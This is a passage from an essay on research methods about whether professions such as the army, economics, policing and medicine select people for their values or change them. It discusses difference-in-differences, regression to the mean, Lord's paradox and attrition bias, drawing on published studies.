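Timing may explain part of this. The Swiss soldiers took their second test around the end of a strict 18 weeks, while the Germans took theirs after service was over, when a temporary gain in conscientiousness could have faded. The German soldiers were also compared with civilians doing community service, which, like the army, presumably requires people to turn up on time and do as they are asked. If community service raised conscientiousness as much as the army did, subtracting one group's gain from the other's would show no effect. The Swiss soldiers' higher conscientiousness on entry might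 be due to selection, but some may already have been preparing for the army, and the German baseline tests came too early to detect that.

Heitz and colleagues also tested whether people's goals of changing their personality affected how much they changed, and found no evidence that they did. This is mildly reassuring about the young man who enlists to become disciplined, but it doesn't cover other motives, such as wanting to get away from home.

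### Taking the course without choosing the career

Many students take an economics course or two with no intention of becoming economists, whereas few people go through basic training without joining the military. If economics teaching makes people more selfish, it should also affect these students, who did not choose the profession.

Several experiments have found that economics students behave more selfishly than others. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, suggest ways teaching might cause this. Students spend years with a model of people as purely self-interested, and it may give them excuses for selfish choices they were already tempted to make. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, argue that teaching could just as well make students less selfish, because economics also teaches that trade benefits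 both sides. In their experience, most students begin the course believing that every market transaction has a winner and a loser.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A player earns a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

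Economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, and other students 38.8 per cent. Men defected more than women and may be more likely to study economics, but Frank and colleagues still found a gap of about 17 percentage points after adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game. The gap nearly vanished when players could make unenforceable promises to cooperate, with economics majors defecting 28.6 per cent of the time and other students 25.9 per cent.

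To see whether training played a part, Frank and colleagues compared students early and late in their degrees, using only the games without promises.

| Defection rate (per cent) | First two years | Last two years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7 | 70.0 | −3.7 |
| Other students | 53.7 | 40.2 | −13.5 |
| Gap | 20.0 | 29.8 | +9.8 |

Other students seem to grow more cooperative during university, while economics majors hardly do. The 9.8 in the corner is a weak difference-in-differences, because the younger and older students were different people. Cooperative students may have left economics after a year or two, or the intakes may have differed. Even if we take the figures at face value, two-thirds of the later gap was there in the first two years, although some of the younger majors would already have taken economics courses.

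Frank and colleagues also surveyed the same students in September and December, in two introductory microeconomics classes and an astronomy class. They asked how likely the students themselves, and strangers, would be to report a billing error in their favour or return a lost envelope containing $100. Shifts toward less honest answers were most common in the economics class whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less common in the other economics class, and least common in the astronomy class.

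This design is better, and the three classes fall in the order we would expect if the content mattered. But there were only three classes, and the questions were hypothetical. A term of lectures on selfishness may simply have made students franker about what people do. Frank and colleagues call their evidence for an effect of training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence for the gap.

When students at the University of Zurich renew their registration each semester, they choose on the form whether to give money to two funds for other students. Frey and Meier (2001), in *Political Economists Are Neither Selfish Nor Indoctrinated*, obtained these decisions for 28,586 students over five semesters. The sums were 7 and 5 Swiss francs, or about $4 and $3. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for all other students.

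Economics students already gave less than other students in their first decision, before they had attended a lecture. The gap was about 3 percentage points after adjustment for age, sex and other factors. Their later choice of specialty is even better evidence of selection. Economics students in Zurich share about two years of basic study and then choose between business economics and political economics, which is closer to what English speakers call economics. During those shared years, 61 per cent of the future business economists gave to a fund, compared with 73 per cent of the future political economists. Both groups were taking the same courses, so the teaching is unlikely to have caused the gap.

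Frey and Meier then tested whether studying economics changed how much students gave. Economics students in the later stage of their degrees gave less, but many students fail the exam that comes before that stage, so those who reach it are a selected group. When Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions only with the same student's earlier ones, the difference between the stages disappeared, and each extra semester of economics had no significant effect.

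The test is less powerful than the size of the data suggests, because only the 7,129 students who changed their minds about giving at least once could contribute to it. Frey and Meier's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of each extra semester of economics on the odds of giving, from an 8 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. An 8 per cent fall each semester would add up to a substantial fall over a whole degree.

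Their figures also contain one sign that the gap widened. After the first registration, other students became more likely to give, and economics students did not. The difference is statistically significant, and it remains so in Frey and Meier (2005), *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, a shorter version of the study. Frey and Meier treat it as a peculiarity of first-time givers, but under the difference-in-differences formula it is a possible effect of the first two years. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which other students changed and economics students did not. Economics lectures are only one possible cause, since new friends or a tighter budget would produce the same pattern.

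*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) came closest to separating the effects of the course from those of the career. When University of Washington students registered for classes each quarter, they could give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied for lower fees. According to Bauman's *New York Times* article, as quoted in Overcoming Bias's *On School's Function*, about 5 per cent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8 per cent of other arts and sciences majors. For Affordable Tuition Now, the figures were 10 per cent and almost 15 per cent.

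Bauman and Rose could see when each of 8,743 students took economics and whether they donated before and after. Economics majors donated less than other students, but taking economics classes did not lower their donations further. Students from other subjects did donate less after taking economics. The lower donations among majors therefore seem to reflect selection, while the courses seem to have changed students from other subjects.

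Guptara (2011), describing the research at second hand, reports that giving fell by 2 per cent after an introductory course for non-majors and by 3.7 to 7.9 per cent after an intermediate one. He does not say whether he means percentage points, which matters because a fall of several points would be huge when only 8 to 15 per cent of students give.

At least two things could explain why only the non-majors changed. Majors may have learned the lesson before they arrived, from school or from whatever drew them to the subject. Or their rate of giving may have had less room to fall, since so few of them gave in the first place.

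Comparing students before and after economics removes only the effect of differences that stay the same. Bauman relied on this comparison in *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, a post on his blog, when he told critics that it accounts for differences in sex, race and income. But a student who turns towards a practical career in her second year may sign up for economics and stop giving to activists in the same term, without either causing the other. Bauman and Rose also concede that less giving need not mean more selfishness. A student might give less to WashPIRG because she has learned some economics and now disagrees with the group. That explanation is harder to defend for a group that lobbied to lower the students' own fees.

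The most direct test is Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues' *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2024). They used difference-in-differences to compare students in four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with students in a large nutrition course, before and after one semester. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023), they measured self-interest with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say, and reciprocity with a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return.

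They found no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish students thought other people were, whatever the course content. The result on beliefs about others differs from the pattern Frank and colleagues saw in their two economics classes. Opinions on policy hardly changed either, except that economics students may have become somewhat less opposed to highly restrictive immigration policies.

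One semester is short, though, and students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one. If the introductory course causes most of the change, as a "loss of innocence" among Bauman and Rose's non-majors would suggest, the baseline was measured too late to detect it. Many of the students were presumably also economics majors, for whom Bauman and Rose found no effect of teaching. The two studies may therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest.

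### When the first gap grows

Selection and socialization often push in the same direction. A profession attracts people who already lean towards its values, and then the training makes them lean further. Researchers call this widening of initial differences accentuation. Jackson described it in German soldiers, who were a little less warm to begin with and whose military life seemed to reinforce this. Segal's American enlistees fit the same pattern, but the English police trainees do not, because their gap from the public shrank slightly.

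Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer provide the largest recent evidence. Liberal students tend to choose left-leaning subjects, and students are more politically divided at graduation than on entry. They calculate that this widening would be nearly halved if everyone studied the same subject. Economics and business students graduated 0.14 standard deviations further to the right than otherwise comparable natural science students, while humanities and social science students graduated 0.09 further to the left. Economics and business students also cared more about financial success (by 0.32 standard deviations) and less about helping others (by 0.10). These measures are closer to values than political opinions are.

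Their comparison partly measures motives. They adjusted for students' politics, life goals and intended subject on entry, so they were in effect comparing freshmen with similar plans who ended up in different subjects. They also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to reverse their results. If it predicted students' later politics as well as their politics on entry did, it would have to be orders of magnitude better at predicting which subject they took. A weaker factor could still have inflated the estimates.

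Another of their tests, which looked at colleges that suddenly added places in economics and business, is less convincing. The share of students taking those subjects rose by about 4 percentage points, and students as a whole graduated 0.05 standard deviations further to the right. If only the extra economics and business students had changed, they would have had to move by 1.25 standard deviations on average, more than five times the difference between economics and the social sciences in the main results. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer accept that the expansions may have affected more than students' choice of subject, so the result supports the idea that teaching matters but is weak evidence of how far a single degree moves anyone.

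A growing gap doesn't prove accentuation by the profession, because the gap can grow without it. Suppose two groups of boys both average 50 on agreeableness at age 12. The future soldiers gain half a point a year and the others gain a full point. At 18 the soldiers average 53 and the others 56. At 20, after the soldiers have served, the averages are 54 and 58. The gap has grown from 3 points to 4, and difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the extra point to the army. A researcher who had also tested the boys at 16 would have found a gap of 2 points, seen that it was growing by a point every two years before anyone enlisted, and expected the last point.

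Short of a lottery, the best comparison group is one that shares the trainees' past and their plans. In a police force that runs two intakes a year, the recruits accepted for the second intake can serve as this group. They applied for the same job and passed the same interviews, and a researcher can test them at the same times as the first intake until their own course begins. If they start to adopt the profession's values while they wait (anticipatory socialization), the comparison will understate the profession's influence.

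## Turning repeated scores into an estimate of change

After surveying trainees and a comparison group before and after training, a researcher has to choose a method for estimating change, and that choice can decide the result. Two careful researchers may start from the same four average scores and disagree about whether the training had any effect. Scores can also change even when people's values have not.

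### Admitting people for their high scores

Suppose a police force gives 400 applicants a conformity questionnaire and admits everyone who scores 55 or more. An applicant's true level is the average score they would get if they took the questionnaire many times. It is 60 for 100 of the applicants and 50 for the other 300. On the day, half of each group score 5 points above their true level and half score 5 points below it.

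The force admits all 100 of the more conformist applicants, who score 65 or 55, and the 150 members of the other group who happened to score 55. These 250 recruits average 57 on the questionnaire, but their true average is 54. If training has no effect and they answer the same questions at graduation, they will average about 54, and the academy will appear to have made them 3 points less conformist.

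People picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, an effect called regression to the mean. This happens because luck helped them to be picked, and there is no reason for it to repeat. Luck here means anything temporary, such as a good mood or a newspaper article read that morning.

A badly chosen comparison group increases the error. The 150 applicants whom the force turned down all scored 45, but their true level is 50, so their scores will rise by 5 points. Subtracting their change from the recruits' change gives an effect of −8 points for a course that did nothing. The scores of recruits who passed the same test but are waiting for a later intake would also fall by 3 points, so comparing the two intakes gives the correct effect, 0.

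The false change appears only because the researcher used the admission score as the baseline. If the recruits take the questionnaire again on day one, they will average 54 both then and at graduation. A force that picks recruits by interview, without seeing their questionnaire scores, mostly avoids the problem.

### Lord's paradox

In *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons*, Lord (1967) imagined two statisticians studying the weights of university students in September and the following June. On average, neither the men nor the women had gained or lost any weight. The first statistician concluded that nothing of interest had happened to either sex. The second compared men and women who had weighed the same in September, found that the men were heavier in June, and concluded that men had gained more.

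The same thing can happen with values. Suppose police trainees average 60 on conformity both before and after training, and a comparison group averages 50 both times. Within each group, people who start 10 points apart end up 7 points apart on average, so the slope of later scores on earlier ones is 0.7.

The first statistician compares change scores. Both the trainees and the comparison group changed by 0, so the estimated effect of training is 0. This is the difference-in-differences calculation from the previous section. The second statistician adjusts for the baseline, usually with a regression or an analysis of covariance, which in effect compares people who started with the same score.

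| Score before | Expected later score, trainee | Expected later score, comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| 55 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 3 |
| 60 | 60 | 57 | 3 |

The adjusted effect is 3 points at every starting score. It equals the difference between the groups' average changes (0 here) plus (1 − slope) × the baseline gap (0.3 × 10 = 3).

Both calculations correctly describe the data. The group averages stay at 60 for trainees and 50 for civilians, but individuals tend to move towards their own group's average. A trainee who starts at 55 therefore tends to rise, while a civilian who starts at 55 tends to fall. The change-score method measures whether trainees moved further than civilians did, and adjustment compares where trainees and civilians with the same starting score end up.

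Neither of those is necessarily the effect of training, which depends on what the trainees would have scored without it. Suppose a share *k* of the 10-point gap would have remained without training. The trainees would then have ended at 50 + 10*k*, so the effect of training is 10 − 10*k*. Change scores give the correct effect only if *k* is 1, and adjustment does so only if *k* equals the slope, 0.7. If the gap would have grown without training, as it did for the invented future soldiers in the previous section, *k* is above 1 and the training lowered conformity, which neither method would show.

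The best guide to *k* is how people entered the profession. If the force drew everybody from one pool and admitted them on their baseline score, the trainees would have drifted back towards the pool's average anyway, and adjustment is the better method. If the trainees grew up in stricter homes and would have stayed stricter than the public in any job, *k* is close to 1, and adjustment produces a false effect. Van Breukelen (2013), in *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies*, reports much the same preference among researchers, who favour adjustment where chance or the baseline score decides who gets the treatment and question it for groups that already existed. Professions are difficult because they combine the two cases.

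Statisticians still disagree about how to interpret the paradox. In *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) quote Judea Pearl, who holds that both statisticians were correct and estimated different effects, and Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, who hold that neither causal claim is right or wrong without untestable assumptions. Tennant and colleagues find this unsatisfying. They think researchers usually want to estimate an exposure's effect on the change not already determined by the baseline, and that both methods aim to do this but have biases that typically run in opposite directions.

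They simulated Lord's students so that men were 12 kg heavier than women at both dates and the true effect of sex on later weight was 6 kg. Change scores gave an estimate of 0.0 kg. Adjusting for baseline weight gave 6.0 kg if the baseline weights were exact, 7.8 kg if they contained random error, and 7.0 kg if the researcher averaged two such weighings. They conclude that researchers should reserve change scores for natural experiments, where exposure is close to random.

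That advice would rule out most of the studies in the previous section, and the simulation doesn't justify that. Tennant and colleagues built it so that half of the 12 kg gap would have disappeared if sex had stopped acting on weight, so *k* was 0.5 and change scores were bound to give the wrong answer. In a simulation where the whole gap lasted, change scores would have been right and adjustment wrong. Their general warning does apply to professions, though. If people join a profession because of their values, and those values would have drifted back towards the average anyway, the parallel trends assumption behind difference-in-differences fails.

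Their point about random error matters even more for questionnaires than for weights. Suppose that nobody's conformity changes, and the slope is 0.7 only because the questionnaire is unreliable. Then *k* is 1, the training did nothing, and the whole adjusted effect of 3 points comes from measurement error. If we know the questionnaire's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, we can correct the slope by dividing it by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.8 within each group, the corrected slope is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and the effect shrinks from 3 points to 1.25.

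A researcher should therefore report both estimates and state the assumption under which each would equal the effect of training. In this example, if the gap would have shrunk somewhat without training but by no more than the slope implies, the effect lies between 0 and 3 points. An extra round of questionnaires before the training narrows this range and helps to check for parallel trends.

### Averages and rank order

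How fast a gap fades also depends on how well people keep their rank in the group. Psychologists call this rank-order stability and measure it by correlating people's scores at two dates. Mean-level change is a change in the group's average. If three recruits score 50, 60 and 70 and each gains 5 points, the average rises but the order stays the same. If the first and third recruits instead swap scores, the order reverses but the average is still 60.

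Socialization could produce either pattern, so a flat average does not rule it out. The review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* found moderate to high rank-order stability for values, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Random error lowers these correlations, so they understate the real stability. On a scale with a reliability of 0.5 at both dates, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if nobody had changed. Trainees' distinctive values would therefore probably persist for some months without the profession's influence, which favors giving more weight to change scores when the outcome is a value and the interval is short.

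A profession may also make its members' values more alike, with lenient recruits becoming stricter and strict ones more lenient, while the average hardly moves. Researchers sometimes look for this by checking whether low scorers rose and high scorers fell, but regression to the mean produces that pattern even when no one's values have changed. Comparing the spread of scores is a better test, because real convergence reduces the standard deviation, while chance variation alone leaves it about the same.

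### When the answers change and the people do not

Random error in the second questionnaire mostly makes an estimate less precise. A very unreliable scale, like the one Bardi and colleagues used for power, can hide a real change. Other measurement errors push scores in one direction.

People like to give answers that make them look good. If they exaggerate by the same amount every time, the exaggeration cancels when we subtract one score from the other. But a recruit in her second week may be trying hard to impress, and by graduation she may feel secure enough to be frank. Her score on the values the profession prizes would then fall, even though her values hadn't changed. Scores can also rise without a change in values, if training teaches people which answers their superiors approve of.

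Training can also change what a question means to the person answering it, which psychologists call response shift. Suppose a first-year medical student who has met very few patients rates her understanding of how patients feel at 6 out of 7. After two years on the wards she understands them better, but she has also found out how much she misses, so she rates herself 5, and subtracting the scores gives an estimated loss of 1 point.

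Researchers can ask her at the end to rate her first-year self again by her current standard. If she answers 4, she has gained 1 point on a constant standard, and her standard has shifted by 2. This method relies on her memory, and people who have spent years in training like to believe that it improved them. Researchers can also have the students rate the same description of an imaginary doctor at both dates. If his rating falls, the students' standards have risen.

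### Idealism and empathy in medical students

All these problems occur in research on whether medical school hardens its students. Most of this research measures empathy, roughly a doctor's understanding of a patient's point of view and feelings. Empathy is a trait or a skill rather than a value, though it is closely related to benevolence.

The sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer described the hardening in *The Fate of Idealism in Medical School* (1958), after observing students at the University of Kansas. The students arrived wanting to help people. In the first year they found that they could not learn everything, so they began to study whatever they thought the faculty would examine, and they came to see patients largely as a source of experience or of tedious work. Towards graduation their idealism returned, better informed, as a concern with how to practise medicine well. Becker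 and Geer argued that the cynicism was a response to the school's demands and weakened as those demands ended.

The study relied on observation in a single school, so there are no scores to reanalyse. Still, a researcher using a questionnaire would have reached different conclusions by stopping in the second year than by waiting until the fourth. The graduates' idealism also differed from the beginners', and a questionnaire that scored both as "wants to help patients" would have missed the difference.

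The best-known measurements come from Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, where Hojat and colleagues (2009), in *The devil is in the third year*, followed 456 students who entered in 2002 and 2004. The students completed the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy on orientation day and at the end of each of the four years. The scale has 20 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 20 to 140. Scores did not change significantly for two years. They fell by the end of the third year, the year in which American students traditionally begin to work with patients, and stayed down until graduation.

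In *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010) re-examined 11 studies of students and newly qualified doctors. They divided each total score by the number of questions to see how far people had moved on the scale used for each answer. Between the first and last years of training, the average answer fell by about 0.2 points. The individual studies ranged from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 0.5. Colliver and colleagues thought this far too small to show that anyone had become callous.

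Dividing the total score by 20 shows what a change means on the questionnaire's answer scale, but it also makes the differences between students look 20 times smaller. A fall of 0.2 on each Jefferson question is 4 points on the total. In a Chinese sample from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students*, totals had a standard deviation of 11.9. A fall of 4 points is about a third of that, a modest decline but a larger one than "0.2 points" suggests. It would put the average student at the end of training below about 63 per cent of beginners.

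The estimate of change also applies to groups, not to individual students. Li and colleagues report a reliability of about 0.8, from which we calculate that chance alone would move a single student's total by 10 points or more nearly one time in five. A medical school therefore could not use the scale to identify which of its students had hardened.

Colliver and colleagues' second objection concerns who answered. Only four of the 11 studies reported response rates for each year of training, and in those the rate dropped by an average of about 26 percentage points between the first year and the last. The true decline was larger than measured if the people who stopped answering were burned out, and smaller if they were warm people who saw no need to say so again. Colliver and colleagues considered the question open, and the next section shows how to put bounds on the error that missing responses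 can cause.

Hojat and colleagues separately analysed the students who had identified themselves at all five sittings and found the same pattern as among the others. The decline in this group can't come from a change in who was answering, but it could still be limited to the kind of student who fills in five questionnaires.

The objection to self-report has held up best. As far as Colliver and colleagues knew, nobody had checked any of the three questionnaires in these studies against patients' views. Two of them, which supposedly measured the same thing, correlated at only 0.41 among 193 students. Colliver and colleagues also suspected that trainees might mistake feeling unprepared for a loss of empathy, or might feel guilty about having little sympathy for smokers who fall ill, a problem similar to response shift.

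Later evidence supports them on this point. Youssef, Nunes and colleagues (2014), in *An exploration of changes in cognitive and emotional empathy among medical students*, gave three tests to 669 students at a Caribbean school. Scores on the Jefferson scale and another self-report questionnaire were both lower in later years. But the Jefferson scale correlated only weakly with the third test, in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. If the other questionnaire is similar, we can't learn much about skill with patients from either.

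### What the decline amounts to now

Reviews now give less support to the claim that empathy declines during medical school. According to *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?*, a 2023 review, a 2011 review found a fall in 10 of 11 studies. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy*, a 2020 review, covered 30 studies. Fourteen found a fall, four a rise and six no change. The other six had ambiguous results, such as a rise on one questionnaire and a fall on another.

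Li and colleagues count about 60 studies from several reviews, of which 27 found a fall, 20 found no change and 13 found a rise. Thirteen of the studies followed the same students over time, and 10 of those found a fall. The rest show almost no pattern, with 17 falls, 18 flat results and 12 rises.

We should give more weight to studies that followed students than to one-time surveys, because intakes can differ a lot. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* tracked 493 students in six intakes at an American school between 2010 and 2019, and found large differences in empathy between the intakes at baseline. Such differences can distort one-time surveys like Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024), *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, which found that clinical students at Leicester scored 1.82 points lower than pre-clinical ones. Even at face value, that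 gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, using the Chinese standard deviation.

But several newer studies that did follow students found no decline. In the American school with six intakes, where students met patients early and throughout the course, empathy was either higher at the end than at the start or no different. *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* followed 336 students from their second year to their fifth, and their average Jefferson score rose from 112.8 to 115.6, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

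The largest rise was at the University of Navarra in Spain. Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, followed a class that took workshops on empathy and professionalism in years four to six. Jefferson scores rose by 7.2 points among the 90 students who answered at both the start and end of the course.

The workshops may not have caused the increase. There was no comparison group, and the response rate fell from 82 to 55 per cent. Scores had already risen by 2.3 points during the third year, when the students had their first clinical placement but had not yet attended a workshop. Empathy fell at that stage in Philadelphia. The students also wrote six reflective essays, which the staff assessed, so they had practice in describing themselves as empathic.

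By contrast, in an earlier study by the same group, students who had taken the workshops rated their own empathy about the same as the class before them did, but actors playing patients rated the workshop students higher. If that is right, the course changed how students behaved with patients, but the questionnaires did not detect the change.

Li and colleagues' own study reports the steepest fall. They surveyed students at Fudan University in Shanghai every year from 2019 to 2023, and fifth-year students scored 11.6 points lower on the Jefferson scale than first-years, almost one standard deviation. Scores on a general empathy questionnaire, which doesn't mention patients, stayed level. Li and colleagues conclude that training reduces clinical empathy but not the underlying trait.

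The figure of 11.6 points depends on the model's adjustment for age. Compared with students aged 19 or under, the model adds 5.7 points for those aged 20 to 22 and 12.3 points for those aged 23 to 25. Students move into these older groups as they go through medical school, so their age offsets some or all of the fall. According to the model, a student who enters at 18 and reaches the fifth year at 22 loses 11.6 points for the year and gains 5.7 for age, a net fall of about 6. A student who enters at 19 and reaches the fifth year at 23 has a net gain of 0.7 points.

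The age figures may not show how students grow, because they come partly from comparing older and younger students in the same year, and people who start medical school late may be more empathic for other reasons. This weakens a reply Li and colleagues could make, that the age gain is maturation that would have happened outside medical school too, so 11.6 is the proper estimate of what the training took away. The analysis also rests on only 104 students, who gave fewer than three answers each on average, and leaves out 106 others who answered only once.

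High response rates are possible. In a six-year Japanese study, *The effect of Humanitude care methodology on improving empathy*, between 93 and 98 per cent of students answered in each of the first four years, probably because they filled in the questionnaire during class. The rate fell to 77 per cent by the sixth year, when students answered just after their exams.

On this evidence, medical students at some schools rate their own empathy somewhat lower after they begin clinical work, while students at other schools rate it the same or higher. Where ratings fall, the drop is probably a third of a standard deviation or less. The Fudan figure is larger, but doubtful. The differences between schools suggest that contact with patients does not inevitably reduce empathy, and that local conditions, such as when students first meet patients, are a more likely explanation for the declines.

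These studies also followed only medical students, so even a well-measured fall could be due to maturation rather than medical training. A better study would also follow law or engineering students of the same age. It would have trained actors rate the medical students' consultations at the start and end of the course, in addition to using the students' self-reports.

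## Accounting for people who leave

Every method for estimating change needs a second score from the people who gave a first one, but researchers rarely get all of them. Some people leave the profession before the second questionnaire (dropout), and others stay but don't answer it (non-response). Both appear in the data as a missing second score, but they mean different things.

Dropout is a form of selection that helps shape a profession, while non-response is only a flaw in the data. The two overlap because people who resign seldom fill in questionnaires about their old job. Researchers should therefore ask employers who resigned and when, rather than assume that everyone who didn't respond is still in the job.

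Either one can look like socialization. When some people are missing, the average of the rest differs from the full group's average by the share who are missing times the difference between the missing and the rest. In the invented police force, the fifth who left averaged 6.25 points less than the finishers, so dropout raised the average by 1.25. Had they averaged 6.25 points more, dropout would have lowered it by 1.25, and a researcher comparing the whole intake on day one with the graduates would have seen a rise of only 0.5 points, although the finishers rose by 1.75.

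Following the same people over time removes that error, but another remains if the people missing from later surveys change differently from the rest. Imagine 100 trainees who all stay in the force. Twenty move 5 points towards its values, 20 move 5 points away and 60 don't move, so the average change is 0. If the 20 who moved away are fed up and ignore the second questionnaire, the other 80 show an average gain of 1.25 points. Non-response can also hide a change. If only burned-out medical students became less caring and none of them answered, the survey would show no change.

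### Whether misfits leave

How much dropout affects a profession's values depends on whether people leave because of their values, as Schneider argued they do. The best evidence for this comes from accounting. In *Matching People and Organizations*, Chatman (1991) followed 171 new auditors through their early careers at eight of the largest American accounting firms and assessed how closely their values matched their firm's. Auditors whose values matched when they arrived adjusted faster, and those with the closest match were more satisfied and stayed longer. Auditors who went through the most vigorous socialization also fitted their firm better than the others, so selection and socialization both seem to have played a part.

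Chatman claims only "some support" for these results, and they concern firms, not the profession. An auditor who dislikes one firm's values may move to another firm and stay in accounting. Dropout could also have produced some of the apparent socialization. If the most demanding firms drove out their worst-matched recruits, the remaining auditors would fit well without having changed.

*Two-Sided Cultural Fit* (Lu, Chatman and colleagues, 2024), a study of emails and surveys from a mid-sized technology firm, suggests that fitting in and sharing values are separate. Whether employees chose to leave was related to how well their own values matched the firm's, and whether they wrote like their colleagues was related to how well they understood the firm's values. A police recruit may therefore learn to talk like her colleagues within weeks and still resign because she doesn't share the force's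 values.

The evidence is weaker for police. Oberfield (2019), in *Change and stability in public workforce development*, surveyed the attitudes, identities and motivations of one intake of officers over ten years. He found little evidence that poor fit with the department was a key reason officers left, or that the department radically changed those who joined. This may still be consistent with Chatman. If a department has already turned away most applicants who would fit badly, the few differences left among its recruits can't predict much about who leaves.

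*Study of Resignation During British Police Training* (Fielding and Fielding, 1987) followed 125 recruits who entered a training centre in Derbyshire in 1979 and 1980. The 27 who resigned within the two-year training and probation period were significantly more punitive towards offenders than the other recruits and more nationalistic, though also more permissive about morality. This differs from the usual story, in which the gentler recruits leave. The resignations would have made the intake less punitive on average, which could have hidden some hardening among those who stayed.

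The 27 also fell into two groups. Some were young, relatively well educated and worried that the job would isolate them socially. Others were older former servicemen with embittered attitudes to crime and punishment. An average over both groups describes neither well. Fielding and Fielding surveyed attitudes once a year, so the ex-servicemen may have brought their bitterness with them or acquired it in the police.

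Much recent research on police attrition doesn't help here, because it records who left but not what they valued on entry. *The Long Game* uses 20 years of personnel records from one department in the American Midwest and finds that age, education and background affect whether recruits stay. *Attrition of police officers as predicted by peer evaluations during academy training* is slightly more useful. It asked 1,248 recruits to each name the three classmates who most needed to improve. Recruits who were named more often were more likely to leave in their first year after the academy, even after controlling for their final exam marks. But their classmates may have been judging competence as much as character.

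Plenty of dropout has little to do with values. Coombs, in *Modeling Attrition in a Military Selection Context*, tried to predict who would drop out of a selection course for special operations troops. Physical ability was the most important predictor in every model, and personality predicted dropout better than cognitive ability did. Dropout may also be too low to matter much. *Female attrition from the police profession*, which tracks whole police careers, reports relatively low dropout, although women leave more often than men. If only 5 per cent of an intake leave, they have to differ from those who stay by 20 points to move the average by 1.

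### Comparing leavers with stayers at the start

The easiest check is to compare the baseline scores of people who later went missing from the study with those of people who didn't. Many researchers do this, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that the missing people don't affect the results. In a small study, this conclusion is usually unjustified.

In the English police study by Bardi and colleagues, 39 trainees answered both times and another 42 answered only in the second week. If the 42 really were 0.3 standard deviations less conformist than the 39, a standard test on groups of this size would detect the difference only about one time in four. The difference would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Yet with more than half the trainees missing, even a difference of 0.3 would move the average by about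 0.16 standard deviations, which is as large as some of the effects researchers in this field report. It is better to report the difference with its confidence interval and calculate how far the result would move if the true difference were at either end of that interval.

Even a convincing baseline match accounts only for where people started. Two recruits may both score 55 on day one, and one may resign in the fourth month because she feels the job changing her, which her baseline score would not have predicted.

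### Following people after they go

The most direct remedy is to keep surveying the people who leave. With second scores from everyone who started the training, a researcher can estimate the effect of starting it, averaged over those who finished and those who didn't. This differs from the effect of completing the training, because leavers received only part of it and then went on to other things.

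Leavers can also help answer the harder question of whether a profession's values fade after people leave it. People who resign are a poor test because their values may have been changing before they left. People who lose their jobs in budget cuts are a better test because they didn't choose to leave.

Austin, Hale and Ramsey (1987), in *Effect of Layoff on Police Authoritarianism*, studied officers who had been laid off and later recalled, one group after about a year and the other after about two. Both groups completed a short version of Milton Rokeach's Dogmatism Scale, a questionnaire designed to measure how closed people are to beliefs other than their own. The researchers reasoned that the groups' scores should differ if the job makes officers authoritarian, and match if officers bring their authoritarianism with them. They also took account of whether the officers had found work in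 the meantime. Race and age were related to authoritarianism, but the researchers concluded that the results supported the predispositional model, in which officers are already authoritarian when they join.

Comparing officers who left one year ago with those who left two years ago can reveal the job's influence only if that influence fades neither too quickly nor too slowly. Suppose police work adds 4 points to an officer's dogmatism score. If that addition halves every year, officers keep 2 points after one year away and 1 point after two, a difference that a large enough study could detect. If it halves every three months, they keep a quarter of a point after one year and almost nothing after two. If it never fades, they keep all 4 points. In either of the last two cases, the two groups would score almost the same even though the job had changed every officer.

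The officers who waited two years to return may also have been the most attached to policing, since those who found something they liked better would not have been in the study. In Police Magazine's *Officer Layoffs* (2011), an officer laid off in Camden, New Jersey, hopes to be recalled but is "not turning down any offers either". The returning officers were also back at work, so any effect the job has on officers may already have resumed. If the department recalled its senior officers first, the two groups would have differed in experience as well as in time away.

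A stronger study would test officers before the layoffs and retest all of them a year later, both those who kept their posts and those who were laid off, including any who had taken other jobs. If dogmatism fell among the laid-off officers but not the others, that would be good evidence that the job had been keeping it high. If it didn't fall, we still couldn't tell whether the officers were already dogmatic when they joined or the job had changed them permanently.

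### Weighting for the chance of staying

When researchers can't find the people who left, they can give more weight to the stayers who resembled them. This works like propensity-score weighting, except that the score is the probability of staying, and each stayer's weight is one divided by that probability.

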